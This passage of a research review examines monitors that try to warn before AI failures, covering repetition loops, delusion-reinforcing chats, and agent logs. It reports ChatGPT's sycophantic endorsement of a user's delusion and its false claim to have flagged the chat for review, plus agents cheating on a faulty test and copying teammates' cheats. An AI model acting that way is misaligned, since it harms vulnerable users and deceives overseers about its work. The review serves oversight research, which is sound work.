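*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bahamondes found that text from GPT-2 settled slowly near a critical temperature of about 0.1. This suggests that a model's output can settle more slowly near a transition, but the experiment examined single texts at fixed temperatures, not conversations approaching a failure. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives the usual warning signs for a mathematical model of coordination, in which the variance and autocorrelation of disagreement rise before coordination breaks down.

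Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, tested for critical slowing down explicitly, in a simulated society of GPT-4o agents that worked in factories, traded, attacked each other and died if they ran out of resources. The researchers instructed some agents to reject a particular value and estimated how close each society was to collapse:

| Value that some agents rejected | Distance from the tipping point | Autocorrelation of population size |
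| --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The order is what the theory predicts. Small differences in autocorrelation correspond to large differences in recovery time, with a disturbance taking about 99 days to halve at 0.993 and 46 days at 0.985. Both columns come from the same simulations, though, so they aren't independent evidence. The societies also started with 3 to 33 agents, and a population still growing towards its resting size has a high autocorrelation too. The main limitation is that the test compared stable societies under different conditions, so it didn't show autocorrelation rising in one society before it collapsed. It also measured the number of agents, not what they said.

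In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on conversations, though they didn't present it as a test of slowing down. They recorded the activations of three open models at each turn of maths, coding and customer service tasks, and measured whether the spread of all the states so far was growing or shrinking. In all six combinations of task and model, the spread grew less, or shrank more, in failed conversations than in successful ones. The difference was significant in four combinations, but not in the two that used airline customer service tasks.

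Like the result from the Wikipedia discussions, this is the opposite of the simple prediction. The two studies measured very different things, but both fit the idea that a failing conversation becomes less varied. If so, low variance may be a sign that a conversation has already settled into a bad pattern, which makes it useful for detection but late as a warning.

Liang and colleagues also used their measurements to decide when a model should reason at length before acting, and report that this raised the success rate from 24.1% to 39.6%. But all these runs had the model reason at length on the first two turns, and that alone brought the average to about 35%. The variance-based trigger also responded to high slopes, although the failed conversations had low slopes. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that variance can identify conversations about to fail.

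A direct test would be fairly simple in self-play. Researchers could very gradually raise or lower one setting, such as the temperature, and insert the same short, neutral remark every 20 turns. If critical slowing down occurs, the conversation should take longer to return to its course after each successive remark, until it doesn't return. Runs with a constant setting would show how often the recovery time rises by chance.

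## Whether an alarm comes before the harm

A monitor can classify a conversation once it is over, detect a failure that is under way, or warn before the failure begins. Classification is enough for reviewing old logs, and detection can limit the damage, but only a warning lets anyone prevent the failure. To tell warnings from detections, researchers need to know whether the alarm came before the onset, which is the first token or turn of the failure.

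### What the usual score leaves out

Researchers usually score monitors by AUROC (the AUC in Litchiowong's study), which measures how reliably failed conversations rank above healthy ones. A conversation's score is normally the highest score of any turn. Suppose a failure begins at turn 6 of a ten-turn conversation, and two monitors' scores both peak at 0.9, one on turn 3 and the other on turn 9. If no healthy conversation scores above 0.5, both monitors have a perfect AUROC of 1, but only the first gave a warning before the failure began.

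De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how much this can hide. They took a real monitor with an AUROC of 0.999 and rearranged its scores in two ways that left each response's highest score unchanged. When they shuffled the scores within each response, the first alarm came before the failure in 96% of the failed responses that raised one. When they kept only the highest score, the figure was 2%. The AUROC was the same in both cases. (Neither version would work in practice, since shuffling moves scores from the failure itself to the start of the response.)

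The same thing has happened in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than guessing, over predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first relevant test or treatment. The tool's predictions may partly have reflected the clinicians' suspicions.

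### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol called PREWARN. It first sets the alarm threshold on one set of responses so that the error rate stays within a chosen limit. It then runs the monitor on new responses with that threshold and compares the first alarm in each with the onset.

They tried it on repetition loops in three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medical reasoning and instruction following. A response counted as a failure if it entered a loop and stayed there until the limit. On the main test prompts, this happened in 3.2% of responses from Apertus, 7.8% from Llama and 8.6% from Mistral. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers then checked the test responses that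 had reached the limit. When the reviewers agreed with Claude that a response looped, they kept its starting point for the loop in 74% of cases for Apertus, 87% for Mistral and 92% for Llama.

The main monitors were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations in one layer and turn it into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe uses the model's own activations and adds almost no computation, while an adapted probe uses activations from a slightly retrained copy of the model, which requires extra computation for every token.

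Six baselines needed no training. One raised an alarm only when a response reached the token limit. Three measured repeated words or phrases, and two measured how confident the model was in its next token. All the thresholds allowed false alarms in at most 5% of the healthy responses used to set them.

With the probes, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral, it came 44 to 108 tokens after the loop had begun. The table gives the share of all loops for which the first alarm was a warning, calculated from the published detection rates and timings:

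| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random alarms | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Token limit reached | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of times a phrase has occurred | 14% | 24% | 6% |
| Share of repeated phrases in recent text | 28% | 36% | 20% |
| Share of repeated tokens in recent text | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Low uncertainty about the next token | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Low surprise at the chosen tokens | 13% | 9% | 5% |
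| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |

The token-limit rule had the highest AUROC on Llama and Mistral, even though it never gave a warning. AUROC was also a poor guide to choosing among probes. At one layer of Apertus, the adapted probe flagged more than three times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as the frozen probe with the best AUROC.

De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained baseline warns of loops much more often than random alarms do, but they compare only loops for which an alarm went off. On Apertus, for example, the alarm came before the loop in 30% of those cases for the best text measure and 25% for random alarms. Random alarms miss about two-thirds of loops, so the gap is larger when all loops are counted: the two measures of repetition in recent text gave a warning about 3.5 times as often as random alarms did. The conclusion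 does hold for the two confidence measures.

These two repetition measures worked best with long windows (1,024 to 4,096 tokens). They seem to identify responses that have been repetitive from the start, which are more likely to loop later. Their median first alarm still came 148 to 301 tokens after the onset, so they are more useful for identifying which responses are at risk than for predicting when a loop will start.

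The study omits an obvious baseline, an alarm that sounds when a response passes a certain length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where a healthy response would have ended. A length threshold that only 5% of healthy responses reach might therefore warn of many loops without using the content of the text. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly rely on length, so we can't tell how much of the probes' warning comes from signs of the loop itself.

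### Stricter thresholds and unfamiliar prompts

The early warnings mostly disappeared when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. At that limit, the median first alarm came after the onset for every probe on every model, by about 40 tokens on Apertus and by 250 to 414 on Llama. When they allowed 10%, the probes on Apertus and Llama warned earlier than before, but the frozen probe on Mistral was still late.

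The frozen probes' alarms also came before the onset less often on programming and medical prompts from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training. The share fell from 66% to 46% on Apertus, from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The median alarm came after the onset on all three models.

The threshold probably explains part of this drop. False alarms also fell, from about 5% to less than 1%, so the old threshold was much stricter on the new prompts. On familiar prompts, with false alarms limited to 1%, the shares were 43%, 18% and 8%, no better than on the unfamiliar ones. The probes may detect unfamiliar loops about as well as familiar ones, and a new threshold might recover some of the warnings.

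The adapted probes did better on average, but their results varied widely. Llama's adapted probe warned before 95% of the loops on programming prompts but only 2% of those on medical prompts. A developer who tested it only on programming prompts would have expected it to warn before nearly all loops.

### What this means for measures of text

This test puts recurrence measures at a disadvantage because they detect repetition, and the onset is the first token of the first cycle. They can raise an alarm before the onset only if the response was already repetitive.

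A model computes its activations from the text, so anything the probes detected was already in the text in some form. Simple counts missed most of it. A better measure of embeddings might detect it. None of the baselines measured variance, autocorrelation or speed of recovery, so these results are only indirect evidence about methods that do. On Mistral, there may have been little to detect before the loop began.

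A loop within one answer is also very different from a pattern that develops over many turns. Litchiowong did study turns in human discussions, and most of the predicted signals faded when measured a turn or two earlier.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect late alarms. Three language models reviewed failed dialogues about customer support, appointment booking and charitable donations, and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5–9% of turns received a high rating. The first such turn came, on average, 59% of the way through the donation dialogues, 73% through customer support and 84% through appointment booking. Strong evidence is therefore often scarce before the second half, though a monitor may be able to add up weaker evidence from earlier turns.

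Baidya and colleagues score an alarm by its position relative to the length of the whole conversation. This makes sense for a customer service call, where the company wants to step in before the customer hangs up. But the score only measures how early the alarm comes relative to the end of the conversation, so an alarm 70% of the way through could still come long after the conversation began to go wrong.

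### When harm is rare

Even a monitor that warns in time may raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only one alarm in 63 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%.

A rate of one harmful conversation in 1,000 is realistic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form a distorted picture of reality or act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. OpenAI estimates, according to an article from Santa Clara University, that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people.

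Failures were far more common in the PREWARN experiment. Out of 1,000 responses from Llama, about 78 looped. The frozen probe raised an alarm on nearly all of these and on about 50 healthy responses, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. If only one response in 1,000 failed and the error rates stayed the same, under 2% of alarms would be correct.

A monitor that checks every message is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If each message has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 1.4% in a healthy 14-message conversation and 63% in a healthy 1,000-message conversation. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, note this bias in their own classifiers, which flagged a conversation if any message in it was flagged. Developers therefore have to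 set the alarm threshold for whole conversations and check it separately for long ones.

The threshold may also fail on ordinary conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes several detectors whose thresholds were set using a benchmark of risky conversations. One detector raised false alarms in 11.6% or 20% of about 1,000 ordinary chats, depending on which version of the benchmark was used to set its threshold. Two others raised none, though this alone doesn't show that they would catch harmful chats of the same kind.

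How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Suggesting a break does little harm to someone who didn't need one, but having a stranger read a private conversation is a serious step. A monitor that is inexpensive to run could also pass its alarms to a more careful one. Suppose the second monitor catches 80% of the harmful conversations the first one flagged, wrongly confirms 5% of the healthy ones, and makes mistakes independently of the first. The 5,075 alarms then shrink to about 314, of which 64 are real. This raises the share of real alarms from one in 63 to one in five, but misses 16 more harmful conversations. In practice, the two monitors would probably make some of the same mistakes.

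### When a delusion begins

A growing delusion may have no clear first turn, unlike a repetition loop, which starts at a specific token. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports on a review of cases in which some users began with everyday tasks, moved on to personal or philosophical questions, and eventually developed a consuming fixation. Each step may have looked like a small extension of the one before.

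Whether an alarm comes before the harm depends heavily on the definition, as the case of Allan Brooks shows. Nolan (2025) describes how Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe during a ChatGPT conversation that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation took some 300 hours over about three weeks. Brooks gave up these beliefs with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

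One possible onset is the first message in which ChatGPT endorsed the discovery. Another is the first time it falsely reassured Brooks when he asked for a reality check, which he told Fortune (2026) happened repeatedly. A third is the first time it urged him to act outside the chat, for example by contacting the US National Security Agency. Suppose these came at turns 40, 90 and 200, and a monitor raised its alarm at turn 80. The alarm would be 40 turns late by the first definition, 10 turns early by the second and 120 turns early by the third.

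For slow processes like this, labeling a range of turns would reflect the uncertainty better than labeling a single turn. Several readers could each mark the earliest and latest turns at which the delusion might have begun. An alarm before the range would count as a warning and one after it as a detection, and researchers would report alarms within it separately. They would also have to measure how often the readers agree. PREWARN had only one human reviewer per response, which may be acceptable for a visible loop but is too few for a delusion.

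A scripted user avoids the labelling problem because researchers know when each theme first appears. The script in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) starts on day 1 with work stress and a factual question about privacy. On day 2, the user suspects that a phone or computer is listening, and by day 4, online recommendations seem to have a personal meaning. But if the user sends the next prepared message whatever the chatbot replies, the chatbot can't strengthen or weaken the user's beliefs, so there is no feedback loop.

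### What simple classifiers found in the Brooks transcripts

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to analyse the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the tools classified more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that the user was unique.

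The tools were classifiers that OpenAI had published as part of its research with MIT. As Phang and colleagues explain, a language model reads one message, with the earlier ones as context, and answers yes, no or unsure to a question such as whether the chatbot used a pet name. The method involves no trajectory, attractor or fitted equation.

Adler ran the classifiers afterwards, so the flags don't show that any alarm went off at the time. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that their signal wasn't connected to the rest of the safety system. OpenAI replied that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation for human review, but it had no way to do that.

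Neither these percentages nor the sycophancy rates in Moore and colleagues' study were compared with rates in healthy conversations. Phang and colleagues intended their classifiers to describe patterns across many conversations, not to judge single ones precisely. An average over the whole transcript also hides the timing. The rate of agreement could have been 85% from the first day, or started at 50% and climbed to nearly 100%.

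If the flag rate was high from the start, counting flags might have been enough. Suppose the classifier flags 60% of messages in healthy chats and 85% in harmful ones. A standard sequential test, which updates the evidence after every message, would need about 20 chatbot messages on average to recognise a harmful chat while misclassifying at most 5% of healthy ones. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would raise the average to about 46 messages. Neighbouring messages resemble each other, so the real numbers would be higher, but a 300-hour conversation would still be long enough for the test.

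A trajectory method would have to improve on this. It might detect a spiral while the flags are still at an ordinary level, for example because each agreement is followed by a slightly bolder claim from the user. It might also raise fewer false alarms, by distinguishing a tutor who praises every correct answer from a chatbot whose praise keeps growing. To show either, researchers would need to compare the method with a simple count of flags on the same conversations.

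### A fair test for long chats

No published study appears to have made this comparison for long chats. It would need harmful conversations with labelled onsets and a much larger number of healthy ones. The healthy set should include long conversations about the same subjects as the harmful ones, such as amateur mathematics, grief and fantasy writing, so that a monitor can't score well just by detecting the subject.

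Researchers should divide the data by user, so that they never use the same person's messages both to set a threshold and to test it. They should also hold back some subjects and at least one chat model for testing, since PREWARN showed how poorly a threshold can transfer to new data. At each turn, the monitor should receive only the text up to that point, so it must not use an average over the whole conversation or the number of turns remaining.

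Researchers should fix the thresholds before the test, at false-alarm rates such as 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Testing the 0.1% rate takes a lot of data, because even zero false alarms in 3,000 healthy conversations only shows that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Harmful conversations can be much more common in the test than in real life, as long as the researchers use the real base rate to work out how many alarms would be genuine.

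Researchers should report, as the main result, the share of all harmful conversations in which an alarm came before the onset of harm, and how many turns before. Leaving out conversations with no alarm would make a monitor that catches only the easiest cases look better than it is. Researchers should also report how often the monitor raises alarms long before the onset, because an alarm 30 turns ahead means little if the monitor had been raising alarms since turn 2.

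The first baseline should be conversation length, because the logs of delusional users include some extremely long conversations. A rule that raises an alarm after 200 turns would flag many of these, but also many healthy conversations with novelists and programmers. Researchers should therefore compare harmful and healthy conversations that have both reached turn 200. Other baselines should include random alarms, hours of use per day, repeated phrases and a running count of flagged messages.

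The hardest baseline to beat is probably a capable language model that reads the whole conversation so far. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested such a monitor in a small feasibility study. After every user message and every reply, Claude Opus 4.1 judged several times whether the user and chatbot were forming an unhealthy attachment. Such a monitor costs more than computing a variance, so a dynamical measure that warned equally early could still be worthwhile.

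Each monitor should first run on stored logs, because an alarm that changes a live conversation also changes the outcome. If an alarm at turn 80 makes a chatbot more careful and no delusion develops, nobody can tell whether the alarm prevented one or was false. Researchers could later measure the benefit of responding to alarms by choosing at random which ones trigger a mild response and comparing how the conversations continue. The response could be a suggestion to start a new chat, as Adler recommends.

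## Reading the logs of agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a program. Many tasks end with an automatic check of whether the agent succeeded, so researchers can collect thousands of failed and successful runs and test alarms on them, which is much harder with chats.

An agent's log contains the model's text, its actions, the results that the tools returned and any changes to its saved notes. Runs can last hundreds of steps. A broken program keeps crashing even if the agent claims to have fixed it, whereas a chat partner may accept a false claim. Such feedback can interrupt a self-reinforcing pattern, or sustain one if the agent responds to every crash in the same way. The rest of the run also depends on files, databases and web pages, so the text is a smaller part of the state than in a chat.

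### From a log to a sequence of actions

The usual first step is to replace each entry with its type. Suppose a coding agent has to fix an error in how a program handles dates. Let S stand for a search, R for reading a file, E for an edit, and T+ and T− for a test run that passes or fails:

| Run | Coded log |
| --- | --- |
| Success | S R E T− R E T+ |
| Retry loop | S R E T− E T− E T− E T− |
| Stalled search | S S R S S S R S S |
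| Drift from the goal | S R E T+ R E T+ R E T+ |

In the last run, the agent has started to tidy files that have nothing to do with dates, but the run looks the healthiest if we consider only action types. Action types also don't distinguish the retry loop from an agent that is repairing five faults one at a time, since both alternate between edits and failed tests. We can tell them apart from the tool results, because the number of failing tests goes 5, 4, 3 when the agent is repairing faults and stays at 5 when it is in a loop.

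*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turned logs from twelve public datasets into graphs of this kind. Each action type is a node, and each arrow records how often one type follows another. Describing the logs took only 6 to 42 action types. On one customer service benchmark, a single graph could replay the logs of four models perfectly, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape these sequences more than the model does.

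Comparing a graph built from successful runs with one built from failed runs gives an estimate of the risk of failure. If an edit follows a failed test 60% of the time in successful runs and 90% of the time in failed ones, each such step multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5, and five multiply them by about 7.6. Features from these graphs predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but that figure comes from complete logs, so it measures classification of finished runs, not early warning.

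### Loops and stalled searches

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when an agent repeats an action. *TIDE* (2026) makes this rule more precise by checking whether the action changed anything. A cycle is a series of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state, and a loop is the same cycle repeated immediately. The loop ratio is

loop ratio = actions spent repeating the previous cycle / all actions

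Suppose an agent in a grid game takes ten actions, five of which are consecutive attempts to walk through the same wall. The first attempt could be useful exploration, so only the other four count toward the loop ratio, which is 40%.

In the game FrozenLake, the ratio was 63.3% for Mistral-7B, 32.0% for a small Qwen model and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but the larger Qwen model looped slightly more in this game, at 37.7%. The measure also depends on knowing exactly when the environment has returned to an earlier state. That is easy in a game, but a web page's clock or advertisements may change while the agent makes no progress.

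Some endless loops come from the software that runs the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for paths that could repeat costly operations without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Developers can fix these before running the agent.

A stalled search is harder to catch because the agent may word each query differently. *Last Step Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which one language model read another's partial search logs and looked for signs such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through the runs, the reading model's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the searching model's stated confidence. But a live monitor can't determine when a run is halfway through. If failed searches tend to last longer, their halfway points also come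 later, so the length of the log at that point partly indicates whether the run will fail.

### Drift from the task

To detect drift, a monitor has to compare the log with the original instructions. It could measure the distance between the embedding of the task and that of each step, but a useful detour, such as reading about time zones to fix the dates, would also increase this distance. Averaging over the steps could hide a single error, because one wrong payment in a 20-step plan would have only a twentieth of the weight.

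In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) instead trained a small network to recognise whether a plan matches its task and whether its steps form a sensible sequence. The network scored 0.88 to 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines the share of bad plans caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Standard methods on ready-made embeddings reached at most 0.69. Flagging every plan in a balanced test set would score 0.67, so those methods may have detected almost nothing. The network's score would probably fall in ordinary use, where bad plans are rarer.

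An agent can also drift by failing to act. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that must return to a carbon-neutral goal but doesn't sell the polluting shares it already holds. The log shows the purchase of a forbidden share but not a missing sale, so a monitor would have to check the portfolio against the instructions. According to the review, such omissions are the more frequent kind of drift.

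*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent that has drifted stays that way. In a simulated stock market, recent models largely kept to their goal of maximising profit, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the experimenters started these models from the log of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often continued to drift. An agent that would rarely drift on its own can therefore stay in a drifted state once placed there. To call that state an attractor, researchers would also have to bring such an agent back to its goal briefly and see whether it drifts again.

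Researchers can also look for drift in a model's activations. In 2024, to detect whether instructions hidden in outside text had changed a model's task, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared its activations before and after it read the text. This method works better for detecting a sudden diversion at a known moment than a slow drift over many steps.

### Predicting that a run will fail

The monitor called PrefixGuard learns warning signs from the outcomes of past runs. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, used 62,227 runs from four benchmarks: web browsing (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), and two sets of mostly computer-based tasks (SkillsBench and TerminalBench). The runs came from 17 agent programs and 39 models, and averaged between 9 and 37 steps. The monitor works as follows:

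1. It sorts the contents of each step, such as the tool, its arguments and its result, into fixed fields.
2. A learned function assigns the step to a mixture of 16 or 32 event types.
3. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability first crosses a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on separate successful runs, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of them.

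They define lead as the share of the run that remains after the first alarm. An alarm at step 13 of a 20-step run has a lead of 35%, and a failed run without an alarm counts as zero. The table compares monitors trained to predict failure within three steps with monitors trained to predict failure at any later point:

| Benchmark | Caught (3 steps) | Average lead (3 steps) | Caught (any time) | Average lead (any time) | False alarms (any time) |
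| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% | 9% |
| τ²-Bench | 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% | 11% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% | 10% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% | 11% |

These are good results for such a small network. When it predicted failure within three steps, it also ranked risky moments much better than a large language model that judged the same kind of log without training. That comparison is a little unfair, though, because a reader may recognise that a run is going badly without being able to tell how soon it will end.

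De Negri and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues label only whether a run failed, so an alarm's lead is the number of steps before the end of the run, not before the step where the agent went wrong. In one failed run, a phone customer couldn't send picture messages. The agent called a tool that didn't exist and repeated several repairs, but never switched the phone from 2G to a faster network. The alarm at step 13 came seven steps before the end, but the agent may already have gone wrong by then.

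Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set. On TerminalBench, the training data contained about 270 runs for each of 89 tasks, so the network could learn which tasks usually fail. In failed TerminalBench runs, the alarm came on average about 30% of the way through, and the network may have raised some of these alarms only because the task was hard. Huang and colleagues say that performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

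### A hard task or a failing run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of this problem. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate, without reading the log, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs but 0.5 within either task, because all ten runs of a task get the same score.

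They then compared failed and successful runs of the same model on the same task, in several large collections of logs. Early in a run, most monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. For example, their reconstruction of Cho and colleagues' method reproduced the published result on complete coding logs, with an AUROC of about 0.8 across tasks, but scored 0.507 within tasks after one turn. Classifiers that used the model's activations did little better than chance. The researchers didn't test PrefixGuard, so it is still unknown how much of its success comes from recognising hard tasks.

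In some runs, the signal grew stronger over time. With three Llama models, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. With a stronger Qwen model, it stayed at about 0.5 throughout. In another collection, which covered 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable models, so monitors developed on weak agents may work poorly on the best current agents.

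Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how good a monitor would have to be to make stopping bad runs early a worthwhile way to save computation. On one set of coding tasks, it needed a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the computing budget. An alarm that only prompts a person to look at the log could be useful with a lower AUROC.

A monitor can also seem to give early warning because the test is unfair. When runs by two Gemini models failed, the monitor in *TRACER* (2026) typically crossed its threshold within the first 3.3% to 12.5% of the run. But the timing test included only failed runs and didn't set a fixed false-alarm rate.

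### Where a run is lost

If only the outcome is known, researchers need another way to find the onset. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured it by restoring the files and context from many points in a failed run and letting the agent continue repeatedly from each. The share of continuations that succeed estimates

V(t) = probability of success when the agent continues from step t

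This resembles a map of basins for a system with random steps. Where V is close to zero, nearly every path leads to failure.

The researchers built such curves for 47 failed coding runs, using an average of 331 continuations per run. In the median run, the largest drop in V came 28% of the way through. The point of no return, from which the researchers were confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%, came six steps later. In one run, a file search led the agent to focus on the wrong part of the program, and successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 to none in 32. In 30 of the 47 runs, however, the chance of success declined over several steps rather than in a single one.

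A point of no return can mean that the agent is trapped in a pattern or that it runs out of steps. Each continuation had only the steps remaining in the original run, and 31% of the continuations used them all. When the researchers repeated ten curves with the full number of steps, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of them.

This method takes too much computation for a live monitor, but it could supply the onset labels that PrefixGuard lacks. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses a label that is easier to produce, the first critical error that the agent doesn't correct. Such labels need checking against restarts. When Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in failed runs, only 7 of 188 answers identified the step where the chance of success fell most. At about two-thirds of the marked steps that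 the researchers tested, the chance of success hadn't fallen.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) places the point where runs go wrong much later. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, measuring how closely each run kept to the tools that most successful runs had used. The two groups showed no detectable difference halfway through the run and differed clearly only at 75%. But this measure compares the sets of tools used so far, which are small early on, and a wrong diagnosis at step 6 can ruin a run long before the agent picks an unusual tool.

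Lee also found that one unusual tool call raised the chance that the next would be unusual by 22.7 percentage points, and calls this drift self-reinforcing. In the simple rule for drift, this is a carry-over of about 0.23. If only the latest call matters, its influence falls to about 5% after two calls, far too quickly to hold a run in a bad pattern. Agents may also have good reasons to use the same unusual tool several times in a row.

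### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share their work, a pattern can also pass from one log to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the faulty test.

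Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions from the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted the cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

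An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway. The rejected code showed these agents how to pass a test that every correct solution failed.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In the networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

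The planted cheater may not have mattered much. At most six of the 191 ordinary agents in each network could see the cheater's code, yet about 21 (11%) cheated in the first round after it appeared, so at least 15 had probably seen no cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been enough to prompt them, since 14% of agents in another experiment cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Running a network without a planted cheater would show how much of the later spread depended on it.

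These results are strong evidence of contagion, meaning that one agent's behaviour makes the same behaviour more likely in another. They don't show whether cheating is also an attractor, though it could be, because contagion could keep bringing a group back to the same level of cheating.

The best evidence about individual agents comes from giving them a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on the new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency to cheat therefore seems to depend mostly on the conversation's context. A longer series of new problems would show whether it persists.

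For groups, researchers could start networks with 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% of agents cheating, then run them without intervention for many rounds. If all the networks settled at the same level of cheating, that level might be an attractor. If they instead stayed low or high depending on where they started, there might be two attractors with a tipping point between them. The researchers would then replace half of the visible cheats with honest code for a single round. If cheating climbed back to its earlier level, the group would pass the test for return after a disturbance. To measure how much of the recovery came from agents reinventing the cheat rather than copying it, the researchers would use networks with no cheats in the record.

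A monitor that only classifies actions by type would probably miss all of this. Honest and cheating runs both consist of reading, editing and testing, and the cheating runs have better test results. To detect the spread, a monitor would have to compare code across agents and record which agents had seen whose work.
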